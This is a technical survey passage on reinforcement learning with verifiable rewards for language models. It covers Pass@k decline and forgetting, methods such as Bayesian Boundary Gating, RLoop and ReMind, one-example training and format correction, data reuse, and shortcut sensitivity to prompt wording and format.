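Average Pass@256 can fall even while the policy starts to solve some new problems. Chen and colleagues tracked 976 problems from OlympiadBench, MinervaMath and the 2025 AIME, with 256 samples per problem at each checkpoint. The base model solved 711 of them at least once. Of the other 265, the policy solved 70 after two epochs and 38 after twenty. After twenty epochs, it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

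Some of these changes are noise. A model that solves a problem about once in 256 attempts will often have no successes in one set of samples and one or two in the next. Chen and colleagues calculated the probability that all *c* successes fall in the later set if the model's success rate has not changed. It is 50% for *c* = 1 and 3% for *c* = 5. Only 3 of the 38 gained problems had five or more correct samples, compared with 32 of the 152 lost ones. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be equally common on average. Losses were four times as common, so the net decline is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for new abilities is much weaker.

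An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence for real gains. They trained another policy only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong. GRPO would give no signal on these problems, so they used a fixed reward of −1 for every wrong answer, which shifts probability from the sampled mistakes to other outputs. This policy's Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower Pass@256, with larger declines at higher success rates.

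Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted gains and losses across a wider range of models and subjects, with up to 16,384 samples per question on some tasks. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved and lost 175 that the base model had solved. Losses exceeded gains in every model they tested, but only slightly in the largest, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which gained 16 questions, lost 23 and kept 2,474.

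When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which all rollouts get the same reward, its Pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.00% to 79.70% in 300 steps. At step 30, the model solved 13 problems that the base model had not solved, but failed 22 that the base model had solved. At step 300, those counts were 5 and 61.

Supervised fine-tuning of the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same training set kept or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On MinervaMath, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.81% against 36.03%) but lower with 256 (55.15% against 66.91%). Supervised training can add solutions that the policy would never have sampled itself.

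### Bayesian Boundary Gating

Chen and colleagues turned the saturation argument into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). It counts the successes among a problem's eight rollouts and multiplies the problem's update by the expected benefit for Pass@*k*:

$$u(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,k(1-p)^{k-1}\;\middle|\;m \text{ of } n \text{ rollouts correct}\,\right]$$

They set *k* to 16 for training, because at 256 nearly all the weight would fall on problems with no successes. At 16, the weights for problems with zero, one, two and three successes are in the proportions 67%, 23%, 7% and 2%. BBG drops problems with four or more successes from the update. It builds on W-RF, an existing method that reduces the weight of correct rollouts to 0.3 so that penalties for wrong answers dominate. The table gives Pass@1 and Pass@256, in percent, for both methods after the full 20 epochs.

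| Benchmark | Base model | W-RF | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the improvement in Pass@1 without the loss in Pass@256. Stopping the W-RF run after five epochs also recovered part of that loss. The ten-point gain on AIME is three problems out of 30, and each method had a single training run, so the small differences may not repeat. BBG saves computation only in the update, because it still has to generate rollouts for the problems it drops.

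### Forgetting during a single run

In *RLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints from a single DAPO run to track learning and forgetting that a comparison of the final policy with its base model would miss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems and sampled 32 solutions per validation problem at each checkpoint. For each pair of checkpoints, they measured learning as the share of problems solved at the later checkpoint but not the earlier one, and forgetting as the share solved at the earlier but not the later. The policy kept solving problems it had failed before, but forgetting often exceeded 10% and reached 35% between distant checkpoints. Accuracy stagnated once forgetting caught up with learning, although training reward continued to rise.

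The validation set was the 30 problems of AIME 2024, so 10% is three problems, and some of them will have come and gone by chance. The difference between checkpoints is still useful, because an earlier policy may have produced solutions that the final one no longer does. RLoop collects these solutions in a repeated cycle:

1. Train the policy with reinforcement learning for 200 steps and save its rollouts.
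2. Keep the correct rollouts for hard problems, those with a success rate below 10%.
3. Discard the trained weights and return to the policy that started the cycle.
4. Fine-tune that policy on the saved solutions for one epoch, then start the next cycle from the result.

After three cycles, RLoop's average accuracy on four benchmarks was 34.35%, against 31.50% for 600 steps of ordinary training. Its average Pass@32 was 55.73%, against 48.29% for ordinary training and 47.62% for the base model. Ordinary training lowered Pass@32 on three of the benchmarks, while RLoop raised it on all four. Zeng and colleagues chose their checkpoints by AIME 2024 scores, which inflates both methods' results on that benchmark, but RLoop also led on the others. RLoop forgot roughly as much as ordinary training within each cycle, and its improvement came from forgetting less between cycles.

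A model can forget problems it has mastered without training for many epochs. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text, on 123,000 problems. They counted a problem as mastered when all its rollouts were correct. Such a problem provides no training signal under GRPO, but updates from other problems can lower the model's success rate on it. Of 1,275 later reviews of mastered problems, 269 (21%) contained at least one wrong answer. Qin and colleagues call the combined flow of problems into and out of the mastered set *correct-set turnover*.

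Their remedy, ReMind, places some mastered problems in a queue. At every fifth step, up to a tenth of the batch comes from the queue in place of new problems, and the policy generates fresh rollouts for them. If all the rollouts for a problem are correct, it leaves the queue. If some are wrong, the group again has nonzero advantages, so GRPO trains on it and the problem goes back to the end of the queue. Reviews make up about 2% of the training prompts. In a controlled comparison from one checkpoint, Qin and colleagues found that the policy retained fewer mastered problems when they delayed the review, and that a 40-step delay reduced retention more than a 5-step delay.

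On eight image-and-text benchmarks, ReMind raised the average score from GRPO's 60.25 to 64.06. The policy trained with ReMind failed about 155 validation problems that it had once solved, compared with about 190 for GRPO. But reviewing randomly chosen earlier problems raised the average to 62.92, about 70% of the gain, so choosing them with ReMind's queue accounts for only the remainder. Training with GRPO for a second epoch did not help as much as ReMind, giving a validation accuracy of 0.497, compared with 0.539 after one epoch of ReMind.

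BBG and ReMind treat solved problems differently because their aims differ. BBG skips a problem with six correct rollouts out of eight, while ReMind trains on one that has slipped from eight to six. At six out of eight, Pass@256 has no room to improve, but Pass@1 can still rise from 75% to 100%. Qin and colleagues also avoid reinforcing problems that remain solved, since ReMind returns to a problem only if the policy has started to fail it.

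### Removing part of the weight update

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, looked for overfitting in the weights themselves. Training changes each weight matrix of the network by some amount Δ*W*. Singular value decomposition writes this change as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

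The term with the largest coefficient σ is the *rank-1 component*. Earlier work had found that this term alone, scaled up to the size of the full change, produces nearly all of the improvement in reasoning. Ye and colleagues therefore trained with GRPO and replaced the accumulated change with its rank-1 component every ten steps.

Ye and colleagues tried this with a Qwen model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and with a Llama model on GSM8K. For both models, the training reward was clearly lower than under ordinary GRPO, while test accuracy was nearly the same. They infer that part of the reward in ordinary training comes from changes that do not carry over to new problems, which they call *implicit reward overfitting*. The inference is indirect because they compared average rewards on training batches, measured while the weights were changing, with accuracy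 on a separate test set.

The discarded changes had some value, since both models scored markedly lower on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, after training with the substitution. Ye and colleagues then applied a single extraction to five finished models. In Qwen2.5-7B-R1, it lowered the SafetyBench score from 77.4 to 73.2, general knowledge on the MMLU test from 74.3 to 71.2 and instruction following from 78.2 to 74.6. Most of the other models also scored lower. The main exception was a Llama model whose SafetyBench score rose from 45.2 to 66.1, but its training had also included supervised stages. Because of these declines, Ye and colleagues do not recommend the substitution as a training method.

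### Whether falling Pass@k means lost ability

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when both get many attempts. According to Chen and colleagues, Yue's group took this as evidence that RLVR does not extend reasoning beyond the base model. On this view, training makes the policy more likely to choose solutions it already had. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this view with a study of arithmetic, in which RLVR changed the distribution of final outputs but did not reshape the model's internal representations of reasoning errors.

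Liu gives the view a mathematical form. Suppose a policy chooses among fixed strategies, with weight *w*ⱼ on strategy *j*, and that strategy *j* solves prompt *x* with probability *q*ₓⱼ. The success rate on the prompt is

$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\,q_{xj}$$

The strategies' weights sum to one, so one strategy can gain weight only if another loses it. If each strategy is the only one that solves some prompts, every increase in Pass@1 must lower the success rate on other prompts. For example, if one strategy solves 80% of prompts and another solves the remaining 20%, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a Pass@1 of 0.62 and a Pass@256 of almost 1. If training moves the weights to 0.999 and 0.001, Pass@1 rises to 0.80 but Pass@256 falls to about 0.85.

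The conclusion depends on the assumption that each strategy has prompts of its own. Liu gives an example with three strategies, each the best on a different prompt. One of them is almost as good as the others on their prompts, so moving weight to it raises average success without lowering success on any prompt. The model also assumes that the strategies are fixed, so training can't improve them or create new ones. Liu's claim that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" follows from this assumption, which rules out the ways it might do so.

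Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss to sparse sampling. If training could use the exact expected reward on a prompt, balanced against a KL penalty, the best policy would turn a success rate *p* into

$$\frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{p\,e^{\beta}+1-p}$$

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. This is higher than *p* whenever *p* is above zero. With β = 3, for example, a success rate of 1% would rise to about 17%. But a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer 92% of the time when *p* is 0.01, and 98% of the time when it is 0.002. Meanwhile, updates from easier prompts keep changing the shared weights, and the rare solution may disappear before training has reinforced it.

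Zhou's account predicts that the model will mainly lose the ability to solve prompts that the base model solves rarely but can solve within 256 attempts. In a test with 3,000 prompts, GRPO did cause losses of this kind. For any prompt that the base model failed in all eight rollouts, Zhou then replaced the usual GRPO update with a penalty for departing from the base model. Over three training runs on olympiad-level mathematics, this improved both Pass@1 and Pass@256 compared with GRPO.

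If Liu's assumptions held strictly for real models, removing the loss at large *k* would also remove the gain at *k* = 1. The methods of Zhou and of Chen and colleagues avoided this trade-off. On MATH-500, BBG beat the base model at every *k* tested, from 1 to 256. The decline in Pass@*k* therefore seems to come at least partly from common training recipes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) takes the more optimistic view, citing earlier reports that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model solves. The counts for ProRL weaken that case, since a model trained for this purpose started solving some new problems but stopped solving a larger number.

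Part of the disagreement is about what Pass@256 measures. A model that generates text by sampling gives every possible output some probability, so a "lost" problem is one whose success rate has fallen too low to show up in the samples. This loss will affect a system that generates and checks hundreds of attempts, but someone who asks once may never notice it. The base model's score at large *k* may also include lucky guesses, because most of these benchmarks check only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses in that range would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wu and colleagues likewise warn that rare false acceptances can affect the results when *k* is large. Training may therefore appear to lose some problems that the base model had never solved by valid reasoning.

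## How few examples suffice and how often they can be reused

A policy trained for twenty passes over the MATH training set lost some of its rarer solutions, but its single-attempt success rate on new problems did not fall. The training set can also be much smaller. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained on a single problem and got almost the same result as with 1,209.

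They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. To fill a batch, they copied the problem 128 times and sampled eight rollouts per copy, so the policy attempted it 1,024 times in every step. The training objective also included a small KL penalty and a small reward for entropy.

| Training problems | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six maths benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.0 | 17.6 |
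| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Wang and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average on these benchmarks, which flatters all the trained models somewhat.

The training problem that produced the 73.6% score asks for the equation of a circle through three points and then for the slope of a line that crosses it. The base model already got the final answer right in 21.9% of attempts. Training on another problem, about wind pressure on a sail, worked nearly as well (72.8% on MATH-500). The base model could usually do all of that problem except the last step, computing the cube root of 2,048. The listed answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, since the root is about 12.70.

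Most of the problems tested produced large gains. Wang and colleagues trained on 14 of the 1,209 problems, one at a time, and 12 of them raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The 14 came from the top, middle and bottom of a ranking based on how much the policy's accuracy on each problem had varied during an earlier training run. Scores rose in every branch of mathematics in the test, and the branch of the training problem did not predict which branch would improve most. After training on one number theory problem, the policy solved 66.1% of number theory questions, compared with 82.3% after training on a precalculus problem.

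### Improvement after the problem is solved

The policy solved its one training problem almost every time before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. The six-benchmark average rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem. Wang and colleagues call this *post-saturation generalization*.

Overfitting became visible only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts at the sail problem, when the policy's solutions to that problem turned into long multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. With the circle problem, this took about 1,800 steps. The policy's answers to test problems remained readable, and at step 1,860 it still scored 74% on MATH-500.

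GRPO gives no reward signal when all eight rollouts are correct, so some rollouts must keep failing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the entropy reward produces these failures by pushing the policy to vary its outputs. At an accuracy of 99.5%, about five of the 1,024 attempts in a step fail. Each failure is usually the only one in its group, so GRPO penalizes it heavily. They hypothesize that the policy keeps trying new ways of writing solutions, and that training on the solved problem penalizes the ones that lead to wrong answers. Without the entropy reward, the policy improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling rollouts more randomly added another 0.8.

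A replication on other models fits this account. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on one problem, with one rollout per round and no entropy term in the objective. The Llama and Qwen models' scores on the MATH test set improved but leveled off at about the time the models mastered the training problem.

Post-saturation generalization resembles *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training data and starts to do well on new data only much later, often suddenly. But grokking depends heavily on regularization such as weight decay, and weight decay made almost no difference here.

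### Where the gain comes from

Wang and colleagues switched parts of the training objective on and off in experiments with the sail problem. One of these parts, the policy-gradient term, makes rollouts with high advantages more likely.

| Terms in the objective | Best MATH-500 score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0 |
| Entropy reward | 63.4 |
| Policy gradient | 71.8 |
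| Policy gradient, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8 |
| Policy gradient and entropy reward | 75.6 |
| All four | 74.8 |

The policy gradient accounts for most of the improvement. The score in the first row is 3.8 points above the base model's 36.0%, presumably because each figure is the best of many evaluations, so differences of a few points in this table mean little.

The entropy reward alone raised the score by 27 points within 20 steps, although it contains no information about which answers are right. This suggests that the base model was failing many problems for reasons other than weak mathematical ability. The checking program looks for the final answer inside a box, and only 60% of the base model's outputs on MATH-500 contained a box. About 40% of its outputs ended in repeated text, which can keep a solution from reaching an answer.

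To measure how much of the gain came from correcting the format, Wang and colleagues trained the policy on a single problem and rewarded it for putting an answer in a box, whether or not the answer was correct. The MATH-500 score rose to 65.4% and the six-benchmark average to 29.2%, compared with 72.8% and 35.0% when they rewarded correct answers to the same problem. Format correction can therefore account for about 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of the average gain. The format reward had much the same effect when they trained on all 1,209 problems, so a single problem can match the full set partly because either can correct the format.

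When a second language model judged the outputs and ignored the boxes, it found correct answers in 35.8% of the base model's outputs and 74.6% of the trained policy's. These figures are close to the program's scores, so the policy did more than learn to put answers it already had into boxes.

A worked example in the prompt can also produce much of the gain without training. When Wang and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter version of the model a prompt containing the sail problem and a model-written solution, its MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on the problem raised it to 79.2%. The example in the prompt raised the smaller model's score only to 59.0%.

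The gain beyond format correction depends on the problem's content. When Wang and colleagues reduced the sail problem to its last step, computing the cube root, the average across the six benchmarks reached only 30.0%, barely more than with the format reward. They suggest that the full problem leaves more room to explore different lines of reasoning.

### Problems that did not work

The two least effective of the 14 problems raised MATH-500 scores by 18 and 9 points, less than the entropy reward alone had with the sail problem. One was listed with a wrong answer and the other was too hard, so the policy almost never earned a reward on either.

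Training on a wrong answer does more damage when the policy can guess that answer. Wang and colleagues changed the listed answer to the sail problem and repeated the training. The policy reached 73.4% on MATH-500 with the correct answer, 12.7, about the same as with the original 12.8. It reached 64.4% with an answer in the millions, which it never produced, and this was roughly its score with the entropy reward alone. When the listed answer was 4, which the base model sometimes gave, the policy learned to answer 4 and reached only 57.0%.

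Larger training sets can contain many wrong labels with little loss in performance. When Wang and colleagues gave 60% of the 1,209 problems random wrong answers, the six-benchmark average fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% wrong answers, the average fell to 31.2%, below the 35.0% from training on the sail problem alone.

Hu and colleagues found that training on one problem could make the policy worse than the base model when the base model solved that problem less than 5% of the time. The Llama and Qwen models still learned to solve their problem every time, but needed about 400 rounds instead of 200. Their test accuracy rose at first and then fell below its starting level, usually around when they mastered the training problem. With GRPO advantages instead of raw rewards, two of five Llama runs and three of five Qwen runs avoided this drop.

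### Reusing a larger set

Tan and colleagues tested how often a policy can reuse a set of maths problems, keeping the total amount of training fixed. If *D* is the number of distinct problems and τ the number of passes over them, every run satisfied

$$D \times \tau = D_{\text{total}}$$

With a total of 50,000 problem presentations, counting repeats, 25 passes would leave 2,000 distinct problems, for example, and 100 passes would leave 500. Each run drew its own random subset with the same mix of difficulties and went through it from easy to hard on every pass. The error rate on held-out problems did not increase significantly for up to 25 passes, but runs with 100 passes showed clear signs of overfitting.

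Tan and colleagues' design does not separate the effect of repetition from that of having fewer distinct problems, because repetition increases as the number of distinct problems falls. They also measured only the average success rate, so their test could not detect a loss in Pass@256 like the one that appeared over 20 epochs on MATH.

The limit of 100 passes seems hard to reconcile with a policy that improved over a million attempts at one problem. Part of the explanation is that the 1,209-problem run also reused its data heavily. At 128 problems per step, it had covered the set about 106 times by step 1,000, when its test scores stopped improving. The single problem therefore matched a larger set on which further training was bringing little improvement. But Wang and colleagues also trained on the 7,500 problems of MATH, which 1,000 steps cover only about 17 times, and the average score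 was just one point higher than with the circle problem.

Larger sets have a clearer advantage in some other experiments. Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that had already learned from long worked solutions, and got an average gain of 6.9 points from one problem and 10.5 from sixteen. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) reports averages of 43.5% for one-example training and 49.6% for ordinary GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a 7-billion-parameter one, the averages were 46.8% and 54.1%. The paper attributes the difference to updates from single responses, so the number of problems may not be the only cause.

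Deliberate reuse can speed up training without improving the final result. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) reused problems that the policy solved about half the time, with a waiting period and a cap on how often each could return. Llama and Qwen models improved faster at first but ended level with models trained the ordinary way. They attribute the lack of a final gain to settings that reused problems too aggressively.

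### Gains outside mathematics

Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved scores on other maths benchmarks, both easy and hard, while scores on programming and science questions stayed nearly flat throughout training. On logic puzzles, some of the larger models got worse, most clearly those with 14 billion parameters.

Studies that train on one example report more transfer. Wang and colleagues' model improved from 48.0% to 55.8% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, after training on the circle problem, but fell to 42.2% after training on all 1,209 problems. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a single elementary algebra problem and tested it on mathematics, several sciences, engineering and other subjects. Its average score rose from 6.4% to 29.2%, compared with 25.0% after training on a selected set of 1,389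 maths problems.

Much of this improvement may again be format correction. Li and colleagues' base model scored 3.3% in computer science, below the 10% or so that guessing would earn on ten-option questions, so it probably often failed to give a readable answer. Adding one worked example to the prompt, without training, raised the average across subjects to as much as 19.4%. A model that learns to finish its answers will improve in every subject, even if it learns nothing new about them.

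### Skill the base model already has

Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already in the base model and that training on one problem brought it out. Experiments by Hu and colleagues strongly support this. Their Llama model rose from about 2% to 40% on the MATH test set in about 200 rounds of one rollout each, and a model cannot learn algebra, geometry and probability from about 200 right-or-wrong judgements on one problem.

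Even rewards that favor wrong answers can bring out existing skill. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-1.7B-Base for confidence in its own outputs instead of for correct answers. The model was trained on each of six problems separately. The outputs with the highest reward were mostly wrong, but the model still went from wrong to right on two unseen problems. Two problems are very few, but the reward contained no outside information about how to solve them. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward, computed from the probabilities of a frozen copy of the model, to train Llama models on translating into written sign-language notation, classifying text and recognizing names. Their scores on training and test inputs stayed close throughout.

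If training mainly brings out existing skill, training on one problem should help little where the base model is weak. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this, using the base model's Pass@k on a task to measure its skill. Minimal training worked mainly on tasks where the model was already strong, while ordinary RLVR also worked on unfamiliar ones. Random rewards followed a similar pattern, raising the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 57.5% but lowering that of Llama-3.1-8B from 32.5% to 26.8%. Both models improved with random rewards on puzzles about newly defined operations. They were already good at these puzzles and showed no sign of having seen them in pretraining, so the effect does not require memorized test questions.

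Hu and colleagues' OLMo model learned to solve its training problem every time, whether the problem was easy or hard, but its test accuracy fluctuated without improving. They measured only Pass@1, so we can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or had skill that this training failed to bring out.

### Information per episode

The second proposed reason for the mild overfitting is that a right-or-wrong reward carries very little information. If the policy succeeds with probability *p*, the expected information in one reward is

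$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5, about 0.08 bits at *p* = 0.99 and zero when the policy always succeeds. The estimate by Thinking Machines of about one bit per rollout is therefore an upper limit for this kind of reward, and the true figure falls as the policy masters its problems.

If training supplies so little information, a very small change to the model should be enough to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a compact addition to them. The smallest version for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters, compared with 8 billion in the full model. On GSM8K and MATH, it reached the same peak performance as training all the weights. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data had already improved its mathematics, which would have made it harder to see what reinforcement learning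 added.

The limit on how much a policy can memorize from the rewards does not explain why 25 passes did no harm. With eight rollouts per pass, 25 passes supply up to 200 bits per problem, far more than memorizing an answer requires. A more direct reason is that GRPO stops reinforcing a problem once every rollout is correct.

Even a small amount of information can change a model's behavior substantially. A single bit is enough to choose between two policies that a model already contains, such as Alice and Bob in the experiments described earlier. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 200 rollouts of one problem greatly improved the Llama model, and about 400 rollouts of a very hard problem left it worse than before training.

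### Tasks the base model cannot do

If training only brought out existing skill, it would fail on tasks that the base model never solves, as ordinary GRPO does for lack of any success to reinforce. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) got past this obstacle by changing the reward partway through training:

1. The policy first earned partial credit for each test that its output passed. It still passed the full set of tests less than 1% of the time.
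2. The reward then switched to all or nothing. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed below 1%.
3. The policy suddenly found the key strategy for that family of tasks, and further training made it reliable.

By the end of training, Pass@k rose from zero to nearly 100%, so the reward did more than improve answer format or make a common solution more frequent. But the policy needed partial credit and hundreds of steps with almost no visible progress, so the result gives no reason to expect the same from a single problem with a right-or-wrong reward.

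Ordinary training on a large set can also greatly improve a model that rarely succeeds at first. On SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles, Wu and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's Pass@1 from 1.5% to 42.6% with correct rewards, but only to 10.2% with random ones. The base model already had some successes to reinforce, so this is weaker evidence of a new ability than a rise from a Pass@k of zero.

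Training does not always expand the set of problems a model can solve. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with reinforcement learning, training raised the Pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but made essentially no new problems solvable. The base model solved more problems than the trained model when each had 64 attempts per problem.

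## Sensitivity to wording and other shortcuts

A fixed training set fixes the wording of its prompts as well as the problems in them. If every instruction to a household robot reads "put a book in sidetable", the policy can learn to respond to the sentence's meaning or to its exact words and template. Both earn the same reward unless some training prompts distinguish between them, as with reaching the coin and running right in CoinRun. GRPO compares rollouts for one prompt at a time, so the wording never varies within a group. The update makes a successful action more likely given everything in the prompt, including the phrasing and the requested answer format. A feature that predicts reward in training but has no bearing on the task is called a *shortcut*.

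Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, planted shortcuts to see when a policy would learn them. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which could search the web or run Python code, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. In one run, every factual question began with a meaningless tag that looked like an entry in a web index. They then tested the policy on GSM8K maths problems, where searching is no help. It searched on 40.1% of problems with the tag and 0.9% without it. Accuracy hardly differed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it) because a policy can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so a test of final answers alone would have missed the shortcut.

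The shortcut disappeared when enough training prompts contradicted it. Yang and colleagues tested another cue, an instruction to put the answer between tags, and varied the share of cued training prompts that were factual questions. When all of them were, the cue raised the search rate on a set of hard maths problems by 21.7 points. At 80% the increase was 11.7 points, and at 70% it was zero. Each condition had a single training run, so the threshold is approximate.

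Cues that suggested programming, when attached to the maths problems, caused little extra use of Python on factual questions. During training, the policy's accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but had stayed flat on maths. Yang and colleagues infer that a policy links a cue to a tool only if it has learned to use the tool well. Their evidence is a single comparison between one tool that the policy mastered and one that it did not. The cue's meaning also mattered, since programming cues attached to the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points.

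Yang and colleagues also tried a different reward, in which a second language model judged each tool call and the policy lost 0.5 points for every unnecessary one. This brought the effect of the cues close to zero without lowering accuracy.

### Rewritten image descriptions

Wording also affects image generators. The GenEval benchmark scores whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colors and positions. In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the prompts and measured how the scores changed. They compared Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), which had no reinforcement learning, to two generators fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, FlowGRPO and DiffusionNFT.

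| Model | GenEval, original prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | Text rendering, original prompts | Text rendering, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Rewriting the prompts raised the scores of the untuned model, SD3, and lowered those of both tuned models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this *prompt overfitting* and conclude that the tuned models had memorized superficial features of the language. But both tuned models still scored well above SD3 on the rewritten prompts. FlowGRPO's lead on GenEval shrank by about half, from 0.34 to 0.18. On text rendering, which tests whether words in the picture are legible and correctly spelled, it kept about 80% of its lead.

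Part of the drop may come from the rewriting. If a rewrite loses a detail, such as the number of objects, a generator that follows it faithfully produces a picture that fails the check. This lowers a strong generator's score more than a weak one's, because the weak one would often have failed anyway. If one rewrite in ten had such a fault, FlowGRPO could lose up to 0.09 and SD3 up to 0.06, and clearer wording in other rewrites could more than make up SD3's loss. Rewriting can also hurt a model that hasn't had this kind of training. The image editor FLUX.1-Kontext fell from 1.19 to 1.01 on a learned measure of editing quality when an off-the-shelf language model rewrote its instructions.

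### Training a rewriter with the image generator

PromptRL trains a language model to rewrite prompts at the same time as it trains the image generator. The rewriting is meant to vary both the wording the generator sees and the pictures it produces, because newer generators produce much the same picture every time for a given prompt. The similarity between pictures for one prompt (where 1 means identical) was 0.92 to 0.93 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.58 to 0.72 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Near-identical pictures earn near-identical rewards, which leaves GRPO little to compare. Rewriting the prompts lowered the similarity for FLUX.1-dev to about 0.85.

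Each training step works as follows:

1. The program takes a prompt from the training set and plans a group of eight pictures.
2. Two of the eight use the original prompt. For each of the other six, the language model writes its own version.
3. The generator produces the eight pictures, each from different random noise.
4. The reward function scores the pictures. The language model also earns a reward for putting its rewrite in the required format.
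5. GRPO computes advantages across the whole group, so the rewrites compete with the original.
6. The generator learns from all eight pictures, and the language model learns only from the six rewrites.

PromptRL training raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.97 when the language model rewrote the test prompts, and to 0.94 with the original prompts. FlowGRPO scored 0.92, but the comparison is not fair because it started from a different generator. The training curves, which give a better comparison, show that PromptRL needed about half as many rollouts to match the final GenEval performance of training without a rewriter.

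The generator's score on original prompts depended heavily on how many of them each training group contained. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report scores of 0.83 with none, 0.77 with one, 0.94 with two and 0.92 with four. They attribute the low score with one to competition within the group. The language model soon finds wordings that suit the generator better, so the lone original nearly always gets a negative advantage. With two, one original can do better than the other, which gives the generator a useful signal about the original wording.

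These scores cover the original prompts and rewrites of them by the language model that the generator trained with. Rewrites by an independent model, which exposed the problem in FlowGRPO and DiffusionNFT, would be a harder test of whether joint training removes it.

### Prompt formats in text environments

In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) kept an agent's task the same and changed only the layout of its prompt. They used two text environments. In BabyAI-Text, the agent moves through a grid using six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". In TWC-Medium, it tidies a house by putting objects where they belong. Every prompt gave the goal, the possible actions, what the agent could see and what it was carrying. One format listed these on separate lines, a second changed their order, a third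 enclosed them in tags, and a fourth wrote them as ordinary prose.

After PPO training on the line-by-line format, two small Flan-T5 models succeeded in more than 90% of TWC-Medium episodes, up from at most 45%. In some cases, success then fell by more than 30% when the format changed. Larger models also did worse with unfamiliar formats. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded in 90% of episodes with its training format and in 72% to 79% with the others. An unfamiliar format could also make successful episodes longer. One agent went back and forth between two actions four times before continuing with the task.

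Aissi and colleagues compared the models' internal activations on different prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. In the smallest Flan-T5 model, the activations reflected a prompt's format much more than the situation it described. Different situations in the same format had a similarity of 0.99, while the same situation in different formats had a similarity of 0.38.

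The similarities were almost the same before training, so reinforcement learning did not cause this pattern. The pattern also does not by itself prevent an agent from handling several formats. Training on all four formats left the similarities unchanged but raised the model's average success across formats from 80% to 88%.

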